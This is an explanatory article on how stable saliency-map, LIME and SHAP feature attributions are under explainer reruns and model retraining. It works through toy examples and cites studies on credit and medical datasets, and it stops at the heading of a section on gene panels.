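# How stable are saliency, SHAP and LIME explanations when data and models change?

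## Feature attributions and what it means for one to be stable

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for how much it contributed to that output. The method that computes the scores is called an explainer. LIME and SHAP are the best-known explainers for tables and text. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the pixels, called a saliency map.

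Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a case built on German credit data. A classifier refuses a loan to an applicant, Alice, with high confidence. SHAP ranks the size of the loan, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the three main reasons. When the researchers run the same SHAP pipeline again on the same trained model and application, the top three are savings, checking account and credit history. Only the explainer's random draws differed between the runs. Alice now has two different answers about what to fix before applying again, and the bank has two different sets of reasons for the refusal if the law requires it to give them.

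How this can happen depends on what the explainer computes, and explainers compute quite different things.

### Gradients and saliency maps

The plain gradient is the simplest explainer for images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, whose score for a class is $S(I) = w \cdot I + b$ for an image $I$. There the size of each weight in $w$ directly measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights equal to the gradient:

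$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its entry in $w$ (for a colour image, the largest value across the three colour channels). It measures how sensitive the class score is to a small change in that pixel.

"Slightly" is the weak point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient gives no credit to the only feature there is. Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (a black image, say) to the actual input $x$:

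$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. However, the method also requires choosing a baseline, and every score depends on that choice.

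Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a layer inside the network instead of the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some kind of visual content. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each cell of a feature map and averages these gradients to get a weight for that map. It then computes the weighted sum of the maps and sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the regions that support the class. The resulting heatmap is coarse (14 by 14 cells for VGG, a standard classifier), so software enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

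These three methods are deterministic, so running one twice with the same model, input and baseline returns the same map. Any instability in their maps must come from a change in the model or the input. A network's gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical, so *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the input.

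### LIME

LIME does use chance, and it needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. It first rewrites the input as a row of switches: each word of a text is present or absent, each patch of an image is visible or greyed out. It then turns off random sets of switches to create variations $z$ of the input $x$, and runs the model on each one. Finally it fits a linear model $g$ to the results, and gives more weight to variations that lie closer to the original:

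$$\min_g \ \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z'$ is the row of switches that produced $z$, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short by capping the number of features with a nonzero coefficient. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution.

A different random sample of variations gives a different regression. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise", reasoning that distant samples carry little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and treats sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook.

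### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP rests on an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should divide what they earn together, when some are worth more in combination than alone. The answer was to let the players join one at a time, credit each with the amount by which the total rises on joining, and average over every possible order. For $d$ features, with $v(S)$ standing for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

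$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The fraction looks forbidding, but it is only the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

For example, let $f(a,b) = 2a + ab$, with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, so an absent feature takes the value 0. The two features can be added in either order.

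| Order of joining | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $b$ | $f(1,0)-f(0,0)=2$ | $f(1,1)-f(1,0)=1$ |
| $b$, then $a$ | $f(1,1)-f(0,1)=3$ | $f(0,1)-f(0,0)=0$ |
| Average | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The scores add up to 3, the total change in the output. Feature $a$'s score includes the 2 that it adds alone, and the extra 1 that the two features add only together is split between them.

On the same model, the plain gradient at $(1,1)$ is 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. Integrated gradients gives 2.5 and 0.5, the same as Shapley, but the two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input $(1,3)$ and a zero baseline, where integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$ and Shapley splits it equally. They acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. If LIME's regression includes each of the four on-off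 combinations once, and a combination's weight is halved for each feature turned off, LIME gives 2.67 for $a$ and 0.67 for $b$. Its linear model then predicts 2.89 at the input, where the true output is 3.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) traced this last discrepancy to LIME's choice of weights. They derived weights that make the same kind of regression return exactly the Shapley values, and named the resulting explainer Kernel SHAP.

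A real model will not accept an input with missing columns, so SHAP needs values for the features it treats as absent. In common use it takes them from background data, a set of reference rows usually drawn from the training data. If $Z$ is a random background row, then

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_Z\big[f(x_S, Z_{N\setminus S})\big]$$

which means: keep the applicant's own values for the features in $S$, fill in the rest from a background row, run the model, and average over rows.

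This is one possible source of Alice's two lists, as the toy model shows. With the single background row $(0,0)$, the scores are 2.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, as before. With the single row $(1,0)$, feature $a$ has the same value in the background as in the input, so $a$ gets 0 and $b$ gets 1. The ranking reverses even though the model and input are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same change of baseline for the product $x_1x_2$, and the scores change from ½ each to 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. They insist that neither answer is a mistake, because each baseline sets up a different comparison. In the toy model, using both background rows gives the average, 1.25 for $a$ and 0.75 for $b$. With more rows, the scores depend less on which ones were drawn. Hwang and colleagues use 100 rows, the usual number in SHAP's own tutorials.

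Sampling the sets $S$ also introduces randomness. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ sets, or 65,536 for the 16 columns of the German credit data. Hwang and colleagues limit Kernel SHAP to 1,024 of them, and it estimates the scores from that sample. Models made of decision trees don't need this sampling, because a variant called TreeSHAP computes their Shapley values exactly and in reasonable time.

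Even without any randomness, SHAP scores depend on how absent features are filled in. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses what the known features suggest about the absent ones, so a high income makes a large savings balance likely. Their practical version fills them in as if features were independent. When features are correlated, the two definitions give different scores, and the independent version also tests the model on combinations that rarely occur.

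### What can change

An attribution is stable if it changes little when something else changes, and that something else has to be specified. Most of the research is on four kinds of perturbation.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random seed | Model and input | Alice's second SHAP run |
| The training run | Training data, input, explainer settings | The bank retrains its model from a new random start |
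| The input | Model and explainer settings | A few pixels shift by an invisible amount |
| The data distribution | Explainer settings | New kinds of applicants arrive, and the bank updates its model |

Explainer-induced variation comes from the explainer's random seed, and model-induced variation comes from the training run. Explanation drift is change in the explanations over time, as the data shift or the model is updated.

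Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, use a credit model to illustrate the effect of retraining. Two of its inputs, annual income and debt-to-income ratio, are strongly correlated, so a model can rely on either and predict about equally well. They suggest that over 20 training runs, SHAP might rank income as the main driver about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) considers changes to the input. It calls an interpretation fragile if someone can find a second image that looks identical to the first and gets the same label, but has a substantially different saliency map.

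In practice, these perturbations often occur together. A team that retrains its model every month and then reruns SHAP sees model-induced variation, explainer-induced variation and drift at once. Hwang and colleagues separate the first two by giving the model and the explainer their own seeds and varying one at a time.

### Measuring the change

Suppose two runs score four features of a loan application as follows.

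| | Savings | Duration | History | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Run 2 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the four squared differences. Here it is about 0.03, which is tiny compared with the scores.

Spearman rank correlation compares the two rankings of the features and ignores the sizes of their attributions. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With $n$ features and no ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / \big(n(n^2-1)\big)$, where $d_i$ is the number of places feature $i$ has moved. All four features moved by one place, so the correlation is $1 - 24/60 = 0.6$.

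Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that two attributions have in common. The two runs rank different features first, so their top-1 overlap is zero. Their top-2 overlap is complete, and their top-3 overlap is two out of three. Some researchers instead use the Jaccard index, which divides by the number of distinct features across both lists, so two out of three becomes two out of four. Alice's lists score zero on both measures.

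So the same two runs are nearly identical by Euclidean distance but quite different by rank. The reverse also happens. If a third run doubled every score of run 1, the Euclidean distance between them would be about 0.43, but the ranking would stay the same. Ghorbani and colleagues avoid that problem by dividing each map by its total before comparing. For an applicant who reads a list of main reasons, the ranking is what matters, and a small Euclidean distance is weak evidence that another run would produce the same list.

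The flip rate of two features is the share of pairs of runs in which they swap order. If savings outranks duration in four runs out of five, the order differs in four of the ten possible pairs of runs, so the flip rate is 40%. If savings outranks duration with probability $p$, the flip rate approaches $2p(1-p)$ over many runs. Its maximum is one half, at $p = ½$, where both orders are equally likely.

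Saliency maps need something that respects the layout of the image, and researchers often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers devised to judge the quality of compressed pictures. It compares two images patch by patch:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the average brightness of each patch, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are the variances, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. If we ignore the constants, a patch of four pixels with values (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 1 against itself, 0 against (1, 0, 1, 0), and −1 against its negative, (0, 0, 1, 1). The score of 0 comes from a covariance of zero, and unrelated noise also has a covariance near zero. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*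 (2022) proves that a random, uncorrelated map achieves a very low SSIM against any other. A low value may therefore mean that the explanation changed, or only that the explainer produces grainy maps.

When the input changes, the size of the change also matters. Sarpong and Commey list a condition called Lipschitz stability, which requires that the attribution never change by more than a constant $L$ times the change in the input. If the input changes by 0.1 and the attribution changes by 0.5, then $L$ is at least 5.

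### Stability and faithfulness

All of these measures compare attributions with each other, not with the model. An explainer that gave all features the same score, for any model and any input, would have a Euclidean distance of zero under all four perturbations, yet its attributions would be uninformative. Stability is therefore separate from faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what the model's output depends on.

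An explanation can be stable because it ignores the model. For example, an edge detector traces the outlines in a photograph without using any model, yet the outlines of a dog can pass for a reasonable account of why a classifier labeled the photograph "dog". For this reason, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) used an edge detector as a point of comparison and proposed the model-randomization test, which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and checks that the saliency map changes. A map that stays the same has a kind of stability, but it fails this test because it does not depend on the model's parameters. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) notes that such a map cannot help debug the model. SHAP has a milder form of the problem. Condensing the background data into a few representative points makes repeated runs agree much better,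 but Hwang and colleagues find that the resulting scores can be far from those that the full background data would give.

Some changes in attributions are correct. In the model $f = 2a + ab$, the gradient with respect to $b$ is $a$, so an attribution for $b$ that stayed the same while $a$ varied would be wrong. Similarly, if one training run yields a model that relies on income and the next yields one that relies on the debt ratio, faithful explanations of them must differ. Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP describes each model correctly in that situation. They distinguish explaining what one particular model learned from explaining what models of that kind tend to learn from the data. Variation across training runs is not an error in the first case, but it undermines any claim of the second kind that rests on a single model.

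Reruns on a fixed model are easier to interpret. Alice's application and the bank's model were the same both times, so the model's reliance on savings or loan length cannot have changed between the lists. The difference can only be defended on the grounds that the two samples of background rows define slightly different comparisons, which is little use to an applicant who sees neither sample.

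## Running the explainer again on the same model

Rerunning an explainer on the same model and input can change the explanation only if the explainer uses random sampling. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM therefore give the same result each time, as does TreeSHAP if the background data stay the same. SmoothGrad, LIME and Kernel SHAP use random sampling, so rerunning them shows how much their explanations depend on the random sample.

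### Why LIME's answers vary

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest to tell benign from malignant breast tumours using 30 measurements, then ran LIME 100 times on one case. Each run drew 1,000 variations of the case and kept five features. Only three features appeared consistently. In a set of 20 runs, 39% of pairs of runs disagreed about the most important feature, although the same two features always ranked in the top two. LIME was much less stable on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 points in time, which LIME treats as 600 features. Over 50 patients, the average Jaccard index between runs was 0.54 for the first feature and 0.34 for the top five.

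LIME's explanations vary between runs partly because of how it weights its samples. For images, a variation with $m$ patches greyed out gets the weight $e^{-m/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) calculated in *GLIME* that, for an image with 20 patches and the default width of 0.25, a variation with half its patches missing gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and even one with a single patch missing gets only about $10^{-7}$. But LIME turns each patch off with probability one half, so only about 2 in 100,000 variations have at most one patch missing. On average, one such variation would appear in every three runs of 16,384 samples.

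When LIME gives its samples tiny weights, the regression has almost nothing to fit. The ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, then dominates and pushes every coefficient towards zero. The order of the features depends on which few samples happen to fall nearest the original image. In one example from Tan and colleagues, two seeds gave explanations with a Jaccard index below 0.4, even with 16,384 samples each.

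### Stability indices and kernel width

In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed two scores computed by running LIME several times. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common, taken over all pairs of runs. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient and measures how often the intervals for the same feature overlap between two runs. Both range from 0 to 100. The researchers tested them on a credit model built from the loan records of several Italian financial institutions, with ten LIME runs per setting. The indices were high when the settings were well chosen, and they showed instability when the kernel width and ridge penalty were poorly chosen. Each check took about ten seconds on a laptop.

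A high CSI is weaker evidence of stable coefficients than it looks. Two intervals of equal width fail to overlap only if the coefficients differ by more than 3.92 standard errors. If the standard errors are right, a difference that large occurs by chance in under 1% of pairs, whatever the number of samples. With very few samples, a regression's coefficients could vary wildly and still score near 100, because the intervals would also be wide. The VSI is a better measure of whether another run would give an applicant the same reasons.

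Widening the kernel gives more samples a meaningful weight, but it also makes LIME's line fit the model less well. When Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, ran LIME at many widths on a model of a simple curve, the CSI rose with the width and the fit got worse, since a single slope had to describe a longer stretch of the curve. Their method lets the user set a minimum quality of fit and searches for the widest kernel that meets it. They also argue for dropping the ridge penalty. Such penalties help with noisy data, but the outputs that LIME fits contain no noise because they come straight from the model.

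In a model of mortality risk, the method estimated that an extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The explanation for the younger person needed a narrower kernel to reach the same fit, probably because the model is more curved in that region, and the narrower kernel made the explanation less stable.

### How many samples LIME needs

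S-LIME keeps the kernel as it is and chooses the number of samples. LIME often selects its features one at a time, each time adding the one that correlates best with whatever the linear model has not yet accounted for. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the estimated correlations of the two best candidates after $n$ samples, and let $s^2/n$ be the variance of their difference. S-LIME accepts the leader only if

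$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

The 2 accounts for the sampling error of a rerun. If the gap is too small, S-LIME divides it by the square root to get a score $z$, estimates that it needs $n(z_\alpha/z)^2$ samples, and starts again with that many. At the 5% level $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, so if the score were 0.5 after 1,000 samples, S-LIME would start again with about 10,800.

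Zhou and colleagues compared LIME and S-LIME on 50 cases from each dataset, with 20 runs per case. LIME used 1,000 samples, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis. The table gives the average Jaccard index between runs.

| Features compared | Breast cancer: LIME | Breast cancer: S-LIME | Sepsis: LIME | Sepsis: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.0 |
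| Top 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Top 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

The cap on samples is necessary because two features with exactly equal effects would never pass the test. Near-ties also require many samples. In a noise-free linear example with true coefficients of 1, 0.75 and 0.7, about 20% of runs with 1,000 samples ranked the second and third features in the wrong order.

### Background rows and feature sets in SHAP

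Kernel SHAP may sample both the background rows and the sets of features. The toy model $f = 2a + ab$ with input $(1,1)$ has only four feature sets, so all of them can be evaluated and only the background can change the scores. Moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$ changes the scores for $a$ and $b$ from (2.5, 0.5) to (3, 0), because $b$ now matches its background value.

Suppose the training data contain the four possible rows in equal numbers.

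| Background row | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (0,1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.375 | 0.375 | 1 |

A SHAP run with $n$ random rows averages $n$ draws from this table. The standard deviation of the gap is $1.58/\sqrt n$, or 0.16 for 100 rows, so a true gap of 1 is very unlikely to be reversed with 100 rows. If the true gap were 0.1 with the same standard deviation, the wrong feature would come first in about a quarter of runs.

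Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured how background size affects explanations of a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 different backgrounds at each of several sizes and explained 13,476 admissions with each one. Going from 100 to 1,000 rows cut the variance of the scores by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable, compared with the factor of 10 that the simple theory predicts.

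They also ranked the variables by total importance over all patients and split the ranking into quarters. The set of variables in each quarter was fairly stable, with an average Jaccard index of 0.87 at 100 rows and 0.92 at 1,000. The exact order was less stable. A score based on which variables sit next to each other, where 1 means no change, rose only from 0.43 to 0.64 over the same range. Summing over thousands of patients does not average this noise away, because the same background sample is used for all of them.

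The second quarter of the ranking was the least stable, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more reliable for the most and least important variables than for those in between. Some of that pattern comes from their Jaccard measure, because a variable can leave the top quarter only by falling in rank but can leave a middle quarter by rising or falling.

The effect of sampling feature sets is harder to isolate, but experiments by Hwang and colleagues roughly separate it from the effect of sampling background rows. Their diabetes dataset has eight features, so Kernel SHAP can evaluate all 256 sets. When they also used every training row as background, disagreement between runs fell to almost zero. On the German credit data, they sampled only a fraction of the sets. Even with every training row as background, the top three features still differed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons for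 the two neural networks they tested. Sampling the sets probably caused this remaining disagreement.

### Four datasets and two seeds

In their main experiments, Hwang and colleagues tested five kinds of model, from a single decision tree to FT-Transformer, a transformer network for tables. They varied either the explainer's seed or the training seed over five runs, which gave ten pairs of explanations per person. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, and the explainer caused more on the two big ones.

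These are the explainer-only results for FT-Transformer with 100 random background rows:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Top-3 set differs | Leading feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

For 67.7% of people in Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious late payment, the leading feature changed across five runs. But when instability was measured by Euclidean distance, the share of unstable comparisons rounded to 0% on all four datasets.

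That 0% depends on the threshold. To decide how much disagreement is a lot, Hwang and colleagues built random reference models. For distances, they imagine two explanations that each divide a fixed total $T$ at random among $d$ features, with a share $\rho$ going on average to the top $r$ features. The random shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, and a larger $\kappa$ keeps them closer to their averages. The expected squared distance is

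$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert^2 = 2T^2\,\frac{1-q}{1+\kappa}, \qquad q = \frac{(1-\rho)^2}{d-r} + \frac{\rho^2}{r}$$

Here $q$ is the sum of the squares of the features' average shares. With their settings ($T = 0.4$, $r$ a third of the features, and the lowest value over a range of $\rho$ and $\kappa$), the threshold for Give Me Some Credit is about 0.125. On that dataset, the average distance between explanations with 100 random background rows and those with the full background was at most 0.01, so a distance above the threshold would be more than 12 times the average.

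The reference for rankings is much stricter. It randomly perturbs one shared ranking twice using a Mallows model, which makes a ranking less likely with each additional reversed pair of features. The threshold this gives is below the smallest nonzero Jaccard distance between two top-3 lists, so any change in the top three exceeds it. The contrast between 0% and 49% is therefore partly due to the difference between the two references. The 49% and 42.9% don't depend on a reference model, though, because they are how often the lists and the leading feature changed.

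Alice, whose two SHAP lists had no feature in common, is an extreme case. Over five runs, no feature appeared in her top three more than three times. For the median applicant in the same data, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs. The model gave Alice a 94% probability of being a bad risk, so a confident prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation. Uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions were at least as unstable for several kinds of model.

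Choosing the background more carefully helped only somewhat. CTE, a method that picks a subset of rows to resemble the whole training set, lowered the leading-feature disagreement on Give Me Some Credit from 42.9% to 32.0%. K-Means, which replaces the data with the centres of 100 clusters, made runs agree closely. But for the decision tree, Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features under K-Means differed from those under the full training background in 89% of cases, against 6% for random rows. K-Means is therefore a poor substitute for the full background if the bank wants to compare Alice with its actual applicants.

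### Rerun noise as a yardstick

Rerunning an explainer also gives a baseline for judging other changes. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest to predict high incomes from US census data, then left the model unchanged. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the model, using three, five or ten bands with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. This rounding, called discretization, is routine in data preparation.

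With unaltered ages, two Kernel SHAP runs ranked the 12 features almost identically, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.997, compared with 0.944 for LIME. Banding ages changed SHAP's score for age by 2.4 to 59 times its rerun noise. LIME's score changed by more than its own rerun noise in only two of the six bandings, so without reruns, some of LIME's noise could have been mistaken for an effect of banding.

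The rankings barely changed. The median Spearman correlation with the original ranking never fell below 0.979, and the median overlap between the top three features was 100%. Even 59 times SHAP's noise was only about two percentage points of predicted probability. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, small changes in the scores reordered the leading features, which happens when their scores are close.

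Some of this variation is a correct response to a different input rather than an effect of the explainer, because banding changes what the model receives. Patel proves that, for Kernel SHAP, banding is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model with both the person's age and the background ages rounded. The predicted class itself changed for up to 5.8% of the 120 people. The study covers only one feature, one dataset and one model.

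### What more computation can cure

Halving the random error takes about four times as many samples. On Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 to 1,600 background rows lowered the share of comparisons with different top-3 features from 49% to 19%. This takes 16 times as much computation, because the computation SHAP needs grows in proportion to the number of rows.

For LIME, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that without the ridge penalty, the coefficients converge to a fixed limit as the number of samples grows. The number of samples that guarantees a given precision grows with $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $d$ is the number of patches and $\nu$ is the kernel width. Doubling the number of patches multiplies the required samples by 128. The exponential factor is about 55 at a width of 1 and about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at 0.25. Such guarantees tend to be pessimistic, but they show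 why narrow kernels need so many samples. Tan and colleagues reach LIME's limit with far fewer samples by drawing variations in proportion to their weights, which wastes almost none.

But the limit itself depends on the kernel width, just as exact Shapley values depend on the background. Drawing more samples doesn't settle which kernel width or background to use. Nor can it make LIME's straight line fit a curved model, or put two equally important features in a meaningful order. Fixing the random seed takes no extra computation and makes every rerun agree, but it only hides the problem. Alice would get the same list each time, and another seed would still have given her a different one.

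## Retraining the model on the same data

A bank that retrains its credit model can get a different explanation for the same applicant, even with an explainer that uses no random sampling, such as TreeSHAP with fixed background data. Such changes are common because many models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

### How equally accurate models come to differ

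Suppose two features are nearly equal for every applicant ($x_1 \approx x_2$). The three models below then make almost identical predictions, but their SHAP scores differ for the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$.

| Model | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 2 | 0 |
| $2x_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

These models fit the data almost equally well, so the choice between them depends on the training procedure. A ridge penalty adds up the squared weights, which gives 4 for the first two models and 2 for the third, so it favours splitting the weight between the features. Lasso adds up the absolute weights, which gives 2 for all three. A tiny difference between the features in the training data then determines which model is chosen, and lasso tends to keep one feature and drop the other.

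Boosting builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) propose that when features are near-copies of each other, boosting favours whichever one the first tree happens to split on. That tree removes part of the signal the copies share. The remaining signal fits the chosen feature slightly better, so later trees tend to choose it again.

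One study used simulated data with five equally important features whose correlation was 0.9. As trees were added to a single model, the leading feature's share of the importance kept growing. The share stayed flat when separately trained models with the same total number of trees were averaged. Making a single model bigger therefore does not stabilize its feature rankings. On a stability score where 1 means identical rankings every time, a single model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, compared with 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model.

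### Fifty models and one set of patients

Caraker and colleagues measured the effect of retraining using the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which contain 30 measurements for each of 569 tumour samples. They trained 50 models with XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, and ranked the measurements by their average absolute SHAP score over the test patients. They called a pair of measurements unstable if its flip rate was above 10%.

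When each model used its own random split of patients into training and test sets, 162 of the 435 pairs (37%) were unstable. When all 50 models used the same split and only the seed changed, 102 pairs (23%) were unstable.

The fixed test set matters because the ranking is an average over test patients. If a measurement mostly affects predictions for large tumours, it will rank higher on a test set with more of them, even under the same model. If the test set changed between training runs, that difference would look like an effect of retraining.

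But a new split changes the patients in the training set as well as those in the test set, so some of the gap between 37% and 23% probably comes from the training data.

The seed mattered in this experiment only because each tree used a random 80% of the training rows. When Caraker and colleagues turned off all row and column subsampling, 50 XGBoost models with different seeds gave identical rankings. Identical rankings across seeds may therefore show only that training is deterministic, not that the ranking would hold on new data. In a separate comparison, giving each model a different 80% of the rows, with no other randomness, made 45 pairs unstable, while subsampling within the same training data made 67 unstable.

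### Published rankings

Several published studies rank the breast cancer measurements by SHAP. Caraker and colleagues took four pairs of measurements in which such studies had ranked one above the other, and checked how often the order flipped among their own 50 models. In the measurement names, "worst" refers to the largest values in a sample.

| Pair | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
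| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |

The experiment did not retrain the original studies' models, so it does not replicate any one study. The test patients also varied between the 50 models, which may have raised the flip rates. Still, a 48% flip rate is close to chance, and a published claim that perimeter matters more than area needs support from more than one model.

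High correlation between two features doesn't by itself cause their ranking to flip. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their flip rate was only 2% because one was clearly more important than the other. Worst perimeter and worst area had closer average scores, 0.940 and 0.901, so a small change in the model could reverse their order.

### A survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common this is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They compared the rankings on a fixed set of 500 rows. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

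In the survey, the flip rate is the share of models that put the pair in the less common order. A flip rate above 10% therefore means that at least three of the 20 models did so. If three models differ from the other 17, the order differs in 51 of the 190 pairs of models, or 27%, so the threshold is stricter than it first appears.

A dataset counted toward the 68% if even one pair of features anywhere in its ranking was unstable. The survey therefore does not show that the most important feature changed in 68% of datasets, although the paper's introduction describes it that way. Datasets with more features also had more chances to be counted. Of those with fewer than 20 features, 35% were counted, compared with 93% of the rest.

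Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. If the less common order has a true probability of 10%, it appears in three or more of 20 models only 32% of the time. But chance can also make a fairly stable pair look unstable. If the true probability is 5%, the less common order still appears in three or more models 7.5% of the time. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they behaved independently, at least one would cross the threshold about 79% of the time. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 68%. On eight of the datasets, changing the size and number of trees and the learning rate gave figures between 50% and 75%.

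### Credit models

The consequences are easiest to see in lending, because US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime, and three unrelated features. They trained 25 XGBoost models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which model was used. The most common swap was between salary and bonus. A single retraining would probably change the top reason for fewer applicants, because comparing 25 models gives more chances to find a difference than comparing two.

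In another simulated dataset, income and debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but a flip rate of only 8%. Income and credit score never flipped, despite a correlation of 0.98, because one clearly dominated the other.

Results on real credit data were mixed:

- **German Credit:** The applicant's type of job and whether they had a telephone swapped places with a flip rate of 40%. That estimate comes from only five models, and neither feature was among the top four.
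- **Taiwanese credit cards:** The features include bills from six consecutive months, and some of these have correlations of about 0.95. One pair of months still had a flip rate of 16% after averaging the scores of 25 models.
- **Lending Club:** None of the correlated pairs was unstable in data on 32,581 loans. The applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much.

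A bank therefore can't tell from correlations alone whether its reasons would survive retraining. It has to retrain the model and compare them.

### Gene panels and the choice of grid

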